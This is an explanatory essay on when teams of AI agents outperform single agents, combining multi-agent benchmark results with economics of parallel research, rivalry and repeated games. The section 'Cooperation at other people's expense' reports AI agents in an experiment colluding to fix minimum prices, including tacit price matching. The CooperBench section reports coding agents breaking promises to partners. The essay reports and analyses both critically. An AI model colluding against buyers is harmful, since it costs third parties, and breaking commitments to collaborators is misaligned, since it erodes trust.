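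Some teams did outperform single agents in individual comparisons. On the harder of two question sets, debating copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with 5,000 tokens, while the better of two single-agent versions scored 45.5%. Teams and single agents also succeeded on different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 1,175 questions both alone and as a team working in sequence. Only the single agent answered 124 of them correctly, and only the team answered another 72 correctly. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which helped it answer some questions but caused errors on others.

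To test what happens when an agent cannot use its context well, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text it had to read. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly ahead. Deleting tokens had a weaker effect, and the single agent kept a small lead even at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team the lead. Dividing the reasoning seems to help most when the text is misleading, and less when it is merely incomplete or padded.

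### What a debate costs

Many comparisons give the team far more computing than its opponent. A debate may call a language model ten times, while the single agent calls it once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposed a fairer opponent, which has the same model answer the question many times independently and takes the most common answer. Each answer is called a sample.

The paper proves that communication adds no information when all the agents hold the same evidence. Stated more generally, if

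*I*(answer; private evidence | shared evidence) = 0

then

*I*(answer; discussion | shared evidence) = 0

where the vertical bar means "given what the shared evidence already reveals". The agents can compose their discussion only from what they have, so if their private evidence tells them nothing new about the answer, neither does the discussion. Five copies of a model that read the same question have no private evidence at all.

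Debate could still help them, because a limited model can improve by working on a question for longer, and a debate is one way to do so. But taking more samples also uses extra computing. To compare the two, one has to know how many samples a debate could have paid for. With *n* agents and *T* rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number as

samples = *nT* + (*T* − 1) × *n*(*n* − 1) × *w*

where *w* is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes as output. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the reading, since from the second round onwards every agent also reads the latest message from each of its *n* − 1 partners.

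Suppose that five agents debate over two rounds and that output makes up half of each call's tokens, not counting messages from other agents. The agents make 5 × 2 = 10 calls. In the second round, each agent also reads four messages, for a total of 20. Each message uses half as many tokens as an independent sample, so the messages add the equivalent of 10 samples. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 independent samples, and a researcher who compares it with a vote among five agents gives the debate four times as many tokens. With ten agents, the total rises to 20 + 90 × 0.5 = 65 samples, so doubling the number of agents more than triples token use.

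A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which *PACE* reanalyses, shows how much the apparent benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. Across 14 combinations of model and test, five agents that debated over two rounds were correct 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a vote among the answers that the same five agents gave before debating was correct 74.7% of the time. Voting immediately would have been more accurate and used a fraction of the computation.

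The full audit covers 516 team configurations from nine studies. In 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, the study also reported a result for several samples. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the several samples. Compared with alternatives that had several samples or a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average and were no more accurate in 74% of comparisons. These averages come from a lopsided collection, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. The nine also include the work of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, so the audit is only partly independent of their findings.

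Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 exam questions. Debate among five copies reached 56.7% accuracy using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples reached 58.1% using about 14,000. The debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five samples without debate. Agents that run on the same model tend to make similar choices even without discussion, and discussion can turn a shared tendency into a consensus.

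Communication can help more when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside test can separate good changes from bad ones, or when the agents run on different models and make different mistakes. Using different models may not be enough on its own. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in web research, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, and decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

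### When each agent knows only part of the answer

Researchers test divided knowledge with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only if members share what they alone know. In the *PACE* version, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four options. They were right 7.7% of the time when they voted without discussion and 18.2% of the time when they debated. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens per question, about a thirtieth as many as the debate.

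Agents that talked to each other did better than agents that didn't, but much worse than when all the facts were in one place. They did worse even than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Every agent mentioned everything that it alone knew in only 6% of cases.

A more capable model narrows this gap considerably. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts came close to 100%.

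Agents may do poorly on such a task because they are bad at combining scattered facts or because they are bad at telling each other about them. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *The Collaboration Gap* using small mazes. They made two copies of each map and hid about half the squares on each, so that the copies together showed the whole maze. In one version, a single agent received both copies. In the other, two agents running the same model received one copy each and had to agree on every move. Because the single agent also had to combine the halves, any drop in performance from the single agent to the pair came from having to collaborate.

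Nearly all of the 32 models did reliably worse in pairs than alone, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025. In one conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. Neither noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model handled the opening turns before a weaker one took over, so much of the loss may come from failing to agree on a common language at the beginning.

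Programmers who work together usually each know most about the part they are writing. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 jobs, each to add two features to the same program. Each agent saw the instructions for one feature, worked on its own copy and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged their work and tested both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both.

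Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, completed only 25% of the jobs, about half as many as the single agent. The researchers had chosen compatible features whose code overlapped, so the loss would probably be smaller on jobs with less overlap. Messages between the agents reduced conflicts when their code was merged but hardly affected the success rate. Many messages were vague or came too late, and agents broke promises about what they would change. In an exchange reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner said it would add the whole disputed section anyway. The researchers expect training that rewards coordination to help more than better instructions would.

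Such failures alter the first test, which assumed that a shared project succeeds as surely as a separate one. Suppose that a shared project succeeds with probability *q* and that separate work always succeeds. Cooperation then leaves each agent with *qV* − 2*r* − *C* on average, and separate work still leaves *V* − 2*r* − *R*. Cooperation comes out ahead when

*R* − *C* > (1 − *q*)*V*

For A and B the left side is 60 − 15 = 45, and a project is worth 150, so they can tolerate a failure rate of up to 30%. If 10% of shared projects fail, each agent has 100 left on average, still more than the 70 from working alone. If half fail, each has 40 left and should work alone, although neither spends more than 15 on coordination. The value of the project, which cancelled out of the original test, now matters, because a failure wastes more when the project is worth more. (The CooperBench results do not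 supply a value for *q*, since the single agent there also failed at about half the jobs.)

### Searching for bugs and building games

An experiment in Anthropic's report comes closer to comparing cooperation with separate work. The company asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all of them shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's finds. Another agent decided which finds were new and valid. In the alternative arrangement, agents worked independently, each searching a part of the code that the researchers had assigned to it.

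Much of the coordinating swarm's apparent saving in tokens may come from its freedom to search anywhere, which independent agents could have had too. Using the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

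Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The independent agents found nine that the swarm missed, even though the swarm used four times as many tokens, so somebody who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to run both. The swarm's members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future.

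Agents that share code depend on each other more than agents that search for bugs, because a bad change can stop everyone's work, while a missed bug doesn't hinder anyone else's search. To study this dependence, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and a change took effect once someone merged it into the main version. The researchers recorded how many proposals were merged and how much agents worked on files that others had written.

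With 80 agents, swarms running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. Many proposals conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Swarms running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes because each agent kept largely to its own files, so the agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged a high proportion of its changes while also doing substantial work on shared files. Telling the agents to adopt set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

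All the games were bad, and Anthropic didn't have one agent build a game alone for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much teams lose by having to coordinate. It does suggest that the loss depends on the model's generation, and that losses measured with 2025 models may overstate those of newer ones. But single agents have improved too, and if one can do the whole job alone, a team has less to add, even if its members coordinate well.

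Anthropic also notes that for agents, unlike people, passing on context takes about as much computing as acting on it. A company can justify an hour of meetings if they prevent a month of misdirected work. An agent that needs as many tokens to explain a job as to do it saves no computing by handing the job over.

### What predicts a gain

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) reduces the choice between a team and a single agent with the same budget to a comparison of two exponents. An agent's signal here is the distance between its accuracy and chance. A single agent's signal grows in proportion to its computing raised to the power β, while a team's combined signal grows in proportion to *N*, the number of members of equal quality, raised to the power *s*.

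Splitting a fixed budget among *N* agents divides each agent's signal by *N*^β, and combining their answers multiplies it by *N*^*s*. Ignoring the resources used by messages, the team has *N*^(*s* − β) times the signal of a single agent with the whole budget, so it does better when *s* is greater than β. With *s* = 0.4 and β = 0.3, a team of 16 has about 1.3 times the single agent's signal. With *s* = 0.3 and β = 0.4, it has about three-quarters.

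Messages that lose information reduce *s*, and so do errors that several agents share. The amount of text one agent can read at once also limits the team, because it caps how many reports an orchestrator can take in. Adding layers of orchestrators gets around that limit, but if messages are poor enough, each layer weakens the signal until nothing is left. The model rests on proofs and simulations, and using it would require measuring both exponents for the task. It also covers only the period of growth, before extra members stop adding anything.

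The exponent β is low when a single agent gains little from more computing, which can happen once its context is too full to use well. The system Anthropic describes in *How we built our multi-agent research system* seems to benefit from this. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test and used 3.75 times as many tokens, or 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Its score per token was about half the single agent's. Because the system used more tokens, we can't tell how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from extra computing. But Epoch AI argues that a single agent of the time could not have used that many tokens well in one context, so giving it more might have helped little.

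Agents with different information have a reason to cooperate only if nobody can easily pool it. In the hidden-profile tests, giving every fact to one agent worked best by far. This isn't possible when the facts don't fit in one agent's context, or when privacy rules, access rights or separate ownership keep them apart. Cooperation then has to outperform an agent that lacks some of the facts, which is much easier than outperforming one that has them all.

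When work can be divided, agents need to exchange fewer messages, as in financial analysis, and can work on the parts at the same time. Anthropic's research system cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% by running searches in parallel, although it used more computing. A single agent may therefore suit someone who pays by the token, but someone who needs the answer within minutes may be better off with a team. Adding agents doesn't speed up planning a diorite wall in this way, because each step has to wait for the previous one.

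## Count what rivalry and repeated effort contribute

When A and B work separately in the invented case, they spend 120 on capacities that already exist, and cooperation would save all of it. It makes sense to treat that spending as waste because every attempt to build a capacity succeeds in this case. If an attempt can fail, a second one may be worth the resources it uses.

Suppose neither agent has a third capacity, Z, and inventing it would be worth 150 to the pair. An attempt costs 10 and succeeds 30% of the time, so one attempt is worth 0.3 × 150 − 10 = 35 on average. If A and B try two unrelated methods, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time, and the two attempts together are worth 0.51 × 150 − 20 = 56.5 on average. If they try the same method, and it works for both or for neither, the chance of success stays at 30% and the two attempts together are worth 0.3 × 150 −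 20 = 25.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *k* its cost, *V* the value of success and *s* the probability that both agents pick the same method. A second attempt is worth making when

(1 − *s*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *V* > *k*

For Z, the left side is 31.5 × (1 − *s*). The second attempt is therefore worthwhile as long as the agents pick the same method less than about 68% of the time.

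### Several prototypes or one

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked through a case of this kind, the development of a fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the figures. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. In 40% of cases, the test shows a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. When the air force tests several prototypes at once, it finishes a good one if there is any.

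Scherer added an option Nelson had left out, which is to build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last turns out poor.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
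| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. Building prototypes in sequence costs least but takes longest. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three at once is best. His earlier memo, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommended parallel projects most clearly when the air force wants a large technical advance, it doesn't know which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

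None of this requires rivals, because cooperating agents can agree to try different methods. In Nelson's example, one air force pays for every prototype. The American atomic bomb programme began with five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so officials could easily have chosen badly if they had backed only the favourite.

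Agents that plan together can also mix the two approaches, starting some projects at once and holding others back in case those fail. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule for a sponsor who wants a 95% chance of at least one success over six periods, when each project has a 5% chance. It starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. For Z, B could wait and try only if A failed, though it would have no reason to wait if the two were rivals who each wanted to be first. If B waited, the pair would still succeed 51% of the time but would spend 17 on average instead of 20.

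### What happens in a race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race in which firms pay to work faster and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's combined speed. A firm that spends more gains partly by reducing its rivals' chances. Because it ignores their loss, it spends more than would be best for society. Too many firms also enter the race. The invention does arrive sooner with more firms, even though each spends less.

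Z shows how large the excess can be. Suppose that any number of agents can each try a different method, at the same cost of 10 and with the same 30% chance of success, and that one successful agent, picked at random, gets the whole 150. Somebody planning for the whole group would stop at five attempts, because a sixth would add only 7.6 in expected value. But the sixth agent would win 22 on average, so it enters, and agents keep entering until there are 14. With 14 attempts instead of five, the chance that somebody invents Z rises from 83% to 99%, while the value left after subtracting costs falls from about 75 to 9.

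These figures assume that the prize equals the full value of the invention. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, notes that studies of individual projects routinely find that society benefits much more than the innovating firm, and treats excessive effort as a theoretical possibility. If Z were worth 600 to everyone together and the winner still received 150, the best number of attempts would rise from five to nine. Fourteen would still be too many, but a smaller race could easily have too few.

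Rivals may also choose methods that are too similar. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) agree that parallel research need not be wasteful, but show that competition can produce the wrong set of projects. The benefit to society is the same whichever team solves a problem, but each team wants to be the one that does. A team that moves to an unusual method raises the chance that someone will succeed if the others fail, but most of that benefit goes to people outside the team.

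Suppose that the best-known method for inventing Z has a 30% chance of success and an unusual one has 15%. Agents that use the same method succeed or fail together, and they split the prize whenever both succeed. If A uses the best-known method, B expects to win 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 by doing the same, and 0.15 × (0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 75) = 19.1 with the unusual one. B therefore copies A, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30%. If B had chosen the unusual method, that chance would have been 40.5%, which is worth another 15.75 to the pair, so two agents who shared the proceeds would try both methods.

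The same crowding can affect which problems people work on. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), competing researchers put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon.

### When research leaks to a rival

Firms that plan their research together may decide to do less of it, even though races make joint research look attractive. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. Research lowers a firm's production cost, and the other firm gets a fraction λ of that benefit for free.

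Let *m* be the gap between the highest price that any buyer would pay and the original cost of making one unit. Let *g* be a number that is larger when research gets expensive faster or when extra sales push the price down more. Each firm then does this much research:

- if the firms choose separately, *m*(2 − λ) / [4.5*g* − (2 − λ)(1 + λ)]
- if they choose jointly, *m*(1 + λ) / [4.5*g* − (1 + λ)²]

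The two formulas give the same result at λ = 0.5. The table uses *m* = 100 and *g* = 2, and assumes the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold.

| Leakage | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Total output, research chosen separately | Total output, research chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.3 | 15.9 | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 31.3 | 87.7 | 104.2 |

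A firm's research helps its rival when the findings leak, but hurts it by making the firm a stronger competitor. When little leaks, the harm is greater. Firms that maximise their joint profit take that harm into account, so they do less research and sell less than if each maximised its own profit. When a lot leaks, the help is greater, and joint planning leads to more research and more output. An AI developer whose rivals can cheaply distil its models is closer to the high-leakage case.

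The result also depends on what the firms cooperate on. If the firms in the 80% row set their output together as well as their research, each does even more research (37.8), but they sell only 84 in total, less than if they had never cooperated.

This model is deliberately simple. It assumes that research always succeeds, so it leaves out the value of trying different methods, and it assumes that cooperation doesn't increase the amount of knowledge that passes between the firms. Its main use here is to show that a joint research budget can fall either because the firms have stopped repeating each other's work or because they have stopped trying to outdo each other.

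### Finding out who can do what

A planner who wants to divide up the attempts has to know which methods exist and who is good at them. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002, translated from a 1968 lecture), Hayek argued that competition is useful because people often don't know such things. If somebody already knew all the relevant facts, he said, competition would be a highly wasteful way of adjusting to them.

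Suppose three agents offer to run Y for A. One of them can do it with 4 units and the others need 10, but nobody knows which one. If A picks one at random, it uses 8 units per project on average. If all three run Y once, the trial uses 24 units, or 16 more than a random pick. A then saves an average of 4 units on each later project, so it recovers the extra 16 units after four more projects. If A has only two projects left, it should pick at random instead.

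Cooperating agents could hold the same trial. Hayek would answer that a manager can direct people only by using what the manager knows, and that much useful knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, which people could not write down in a report. Prices let people act on that knowledge without reporting it. How much this matters for AI agents depends on how well tests predict their work. A developer that can run every candidate on a representative set of tasks can learn much of what a market would reveal.

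Hayek granted that discovering facts through competition takes considerable resources. He wanted to compare competition with other available methods, not with what an all-knowing planner could do. That standard is fair, but he also held that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases that matter, because checking would require already knowing the facts it is meant to discover. His evidence was that societies that rely on competition have done better, and it is hard to derive a figure for a particular group of agents from that.

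Economists have also tried to measure whether competition makes firms innovate more, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys this work. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit if it invests in research and its profit if it doesn't. In a 1962 model by Kenneth Arrow, a monopolist has less to gain than a competitive firm because profits from a new process replace profits the monopolist already earns. If a monopolist makes 60 today and would make 100 with the invention, it gains 40, while a newcomer that makes nothing today could gain the full 100. Arrow's result assumes that the inventor can keep others from using the invention. Without that protection, each extra rival usually reduces what an inventor can earn, so competition can discourage research.

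Gilbert found modest support for the view that large businesses profit more from improvements to production processes, because they can apply each improvement to more output. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does. Few of the studies he reviewed accounted for all the conditions that matter in theory.

The best-known attempt to reconcile the two effects is a 2005 study of British firms by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. As competition increased, innovation, measured by patents, first rose and then fell. They argue that firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, while a firm that is far behind gives up when competition would leave it little profit from catching up. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi instead found a mildly negative relationship in American data, and suggested that the results may differ because British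 rivals were more evenly matched. How evenly matched agents are may therefore matter more than their number.

### Rivalry among AI agents

Competition has worked well in AI training. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules and games against itself, and later beat earlier versions that had studied human games. This method, called self-play, gives the learner an opponent that improves at the same pace, and it works well in games with a clear winner. But DeepMind ran both sides and kept everything they learned, so the rivalry was part of a single plan, like the competing prototypes of Nelson's air force.

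In more recent experiments, agents can do things besides trying to win. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, trained four agents in a game similar to Minecraft. The agents had to find food, avoid monsters and make tools, and earned a reward for each of 22 achievements. In a competitive version, where an agent also earned 1 point for attacking another and lost 0.5 when attacked, the agents made fewer achievements. Ye and colleagues contrasted this result with a 2019 project by Joseph Suarez and others, who had suggested that competition causes more complex behaviour to emerge.

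Achievements also fell when all four agents received the same shared reward, possibly because an agent then had trouble telling which of its own actions had produced the reward. The agents did best with separate rewards and no attacks. Even then, they helped one another unintentionally. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time.

The competitive result is narrow because the researchers rewarded the agents as much for an attack as for an achievement, which gave the agents a reason to spend time on attacks. A contest to reach the most achievements might have turned out differently.

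Rivalry between groups can also affect cooperation inside them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both refuse. They compared three tournaments. In the first, each agent played repeated rounds against all the others for its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. The third combined the two, with teams competing and agents playing their teammates as well as their opponents.

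| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Combining repeated play with rivalry increased how often Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated, mostly between teammates. Rivalry alone did not raise cooperation much in Qwen3 and lowered it in Phi4. Cogito, which understood the game least, cooperated most under rivalry alone.

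Part of the increase may come from the instructions. In the combined tournament, the researchers told agents to seek the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so agents that followed the instruction would cooperate with teammates even without pressure from the other side. Because agents could leave matches early, Tonini and Galke did not compare total scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra cooperation made the six agents better off overall.

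### When the copies think alike

A company can get more attempts at a problem by running more copies of one model, but the copies may not be independent enough to make the extra attempts worthwhile. Anthropic found that Claude agents in similar situations often make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When it asked a swarm to have each member create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

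Picking the same name does no harm in itself, and two agents can fail independently at the same kind of project. But if two copies pick the same method for inventing Z 80% of the time, and the method works for both or neither, the second attempt adds only 0.2 × 31.5 = 6.3 in expected value and costs 10, so the company should run one copy. A bad decision by one copy is also probably a bad decision by many.

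Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different companies' models. Among copies of one model, a coordinator may be able to add variety that the agents would not produce on their own by assigning them different methods. In the bug search described earlier, agents assigned to parts of the code found some flaws that a much larger swarm missed, although the swarm ran on the same model and could look anywhere.

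### Cooperation at other people's expense

Similar agents may also find it easy to stop competing. Anthropic placed between three and eight Claude agents in a market where all of them bought the same product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counted as collusion. (Matching prices are not enough to prove it, because sellers with equal costs can also end up at the same price by undercutting each other. In that case the price would be close to the wholesale cost.)

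Coordination used very little of the agents' resources and served their interests, so it was a success by the standards used so far. To see what it can cost others, suppose three sellers pay 10 for each unit and face ten buyers. The first buyer would pay up to 11, the second up to 12, and so on up to 20. Under strong competition, the price falls to about 10 and everyone buys. The buyers pay 55 less in total than the product is worth to them, and the sellers make almost no profit.

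If the sellers agree on a price of 15, only six people still buy. The sellers make 6 × 5 = 30, while the buyers' gain falls from 55 to 15. Of the 40 the buyers lose, 30 goes to the sellers and 10 goes to nobody, because four people who valued the product above its cost went without it. Someone who counted only the three sellers would report a joint surplus of 30.

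## Check whether each agent gains by keeping the bargain

The three sellers who agreed on a price of 15 made a profit of 10 each. If one of them had charged 14 while the others stayed at 15, it would have sold to all seven buyers willing to pay 14 and made 28. Agents can therefore all benefit from a bargain and still each have a reason to break it. A and B face the same problem, because their result of 115 each depends on agents sharing the capacity they promise to share.

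### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B have each spent 15 on coordination. A must now run X for both projects and B must run Y for both, and running a capacity for the partner takes 10. If A withholds X but can still use Y, it saves that 10 and has 125 left. B must then spend 60 to reproduce X and 10 to run it, on top of the 20 it spends running Y for both projects, so it has 45 left. If both withhold, each has 150 − 15 − 20 − 60 = 55 left.

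| | B supplies Y | B withholds Y |
|---|---|---|
| A supplies X | 115 each | A 45, B 125 |
| A withholds X | A 125, B 45 | 55 each |

A ends up with 10 more by withholding, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to withhold, which leaves them with less than half of what they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Tonini and Galke's agents played.

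An agent that expects this will work separately and keep 70 rather than spend 15 on coordination. The joint surplus of 90 is still available, but neither agent can trust the other enough to collect it. Thinking harder about a single round only makes the case for withholding clearer.

### When the agents meet again

Withholding is less attractive if it ends a profitable relationship. Suppose A and B deal with each other repeatedly, but work separately forever after any breach. This threat is believable because working separately is itself an equilibrium.

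Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if the relationship might end. A breach gains *r*, the cost of running a capacity for the partner, once. It loses *R* − *C*, the saving from cooperation, in every later round. Those later rounds have a combined weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is therefore at least as good as breaking it when

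(*R* − *C*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *r*

or, rearranged,

δ ≥ *r* / (*r* + *R* − *C*)

For A and B, *r* is 10 and *C* is 15. The last column of the table applies to perfectly patient agents, for whom δ is just the chance of another round.

| Reproduction cost | Saving per round | Lowest δ that sustains the bargain | Rounds the agents must expect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
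| 20 | 5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.91 | 11 |

When copying takes few resources, cooperation saves less. The remaining saving is also harder to protect, because an agent that can easily replace its partner loses little if that partner leaves.

The threat also depends on how quickly the other agent notices a breach. Suppose A saves 10 a round by doing careless work on X, and B takes five rounds to find out. A then gets that saving five times before it loses anything, which raises the lowest δ from 0.18 to 0.71. A known final round is worse, because nothing follows it and so both agents withhold in it. Neither can then lose anything by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

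### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, two programs scored 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected (refused to cooperate). If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other 0. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won the first tournament against 13 others. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 entries, whose authors did not know how long the matches would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice (never defecting first), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple and free of envy.

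For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. A related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of a cycle of retaliation, won 31%, so with different luck another program might have won Axelrod's tournament.

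The mix of entries also favoured tit for tat. Many entrants had read about its success in the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it, and on average the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. The leaders cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker programs.

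Mistakes are also a problem for tit for tat. If A and B both follow it and A withholds once by accident, B withholds in the next round, A in the one after, and so on. Each then alternates between 125 and 45, averaging 85 instead of 115. The threat of permanent separate work does even worse, since one accident leaves each agent with 45 less in every later round. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, cooperation among the original entries fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program again did better than tit for tat. Knight and colleagues' revised advice includes being generous where errors are likely, adapting to how cooperative the others are, and being "a little envious".

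### Repetition can also protect bad bargains

Repeated play makes cooperation possible, but working separately in every round remains an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Folk theorems in game theory show that agents who are patient enough can sustain almost any division of the gains that leaves each better off than its fallback.

Suppose B charges A a fee of 40 in advance each round, leaving A with 75 and B with 155. The arrangement can last because A still does better than the 70 it would have alone, but A now loses only 5 a round if the arrangement ends. A will keep supplying X only if δ is at least 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67, compared with 0.18 under equal shares. Charging the fee therefore increases B's risk of being cheated.

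### How much self-interest can waste

With thousands of agents, it may be impractical to watch and punish each one. The price of anarchy measures how bad the outcome gets if they all act in their own interest. It is the total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, worked it out for traffic. The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from one town to another. The first always takes an hour. The second takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour on it. If half the drivers took the first road instead, they would be no worse off, and the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be

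½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is never higher than 4/3 in a network of any size where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. The two roads show the idea behind the proof. If only half the drivers travel, the best plan puts them all on the second road, for a total travel time of ½ × ½ = ¼. Each further driver adds at least an hour to the total, either by spending an hour on the first road or by spending at least half an hour on the second and adding at least another half hour spread over everyone already there. The other half of the drivers therefore add at least ½, so no plan can bring the total below ¾.

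The bound no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. If the second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour there. Yet sending 21% of the drivers down the first road would cut the journey for the rest to under six minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. With *x*¹⁰⁰ it is about 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. However steeply delays rise, self-interested drivers never spend more total time than the best plan would need for twice as many drivers.

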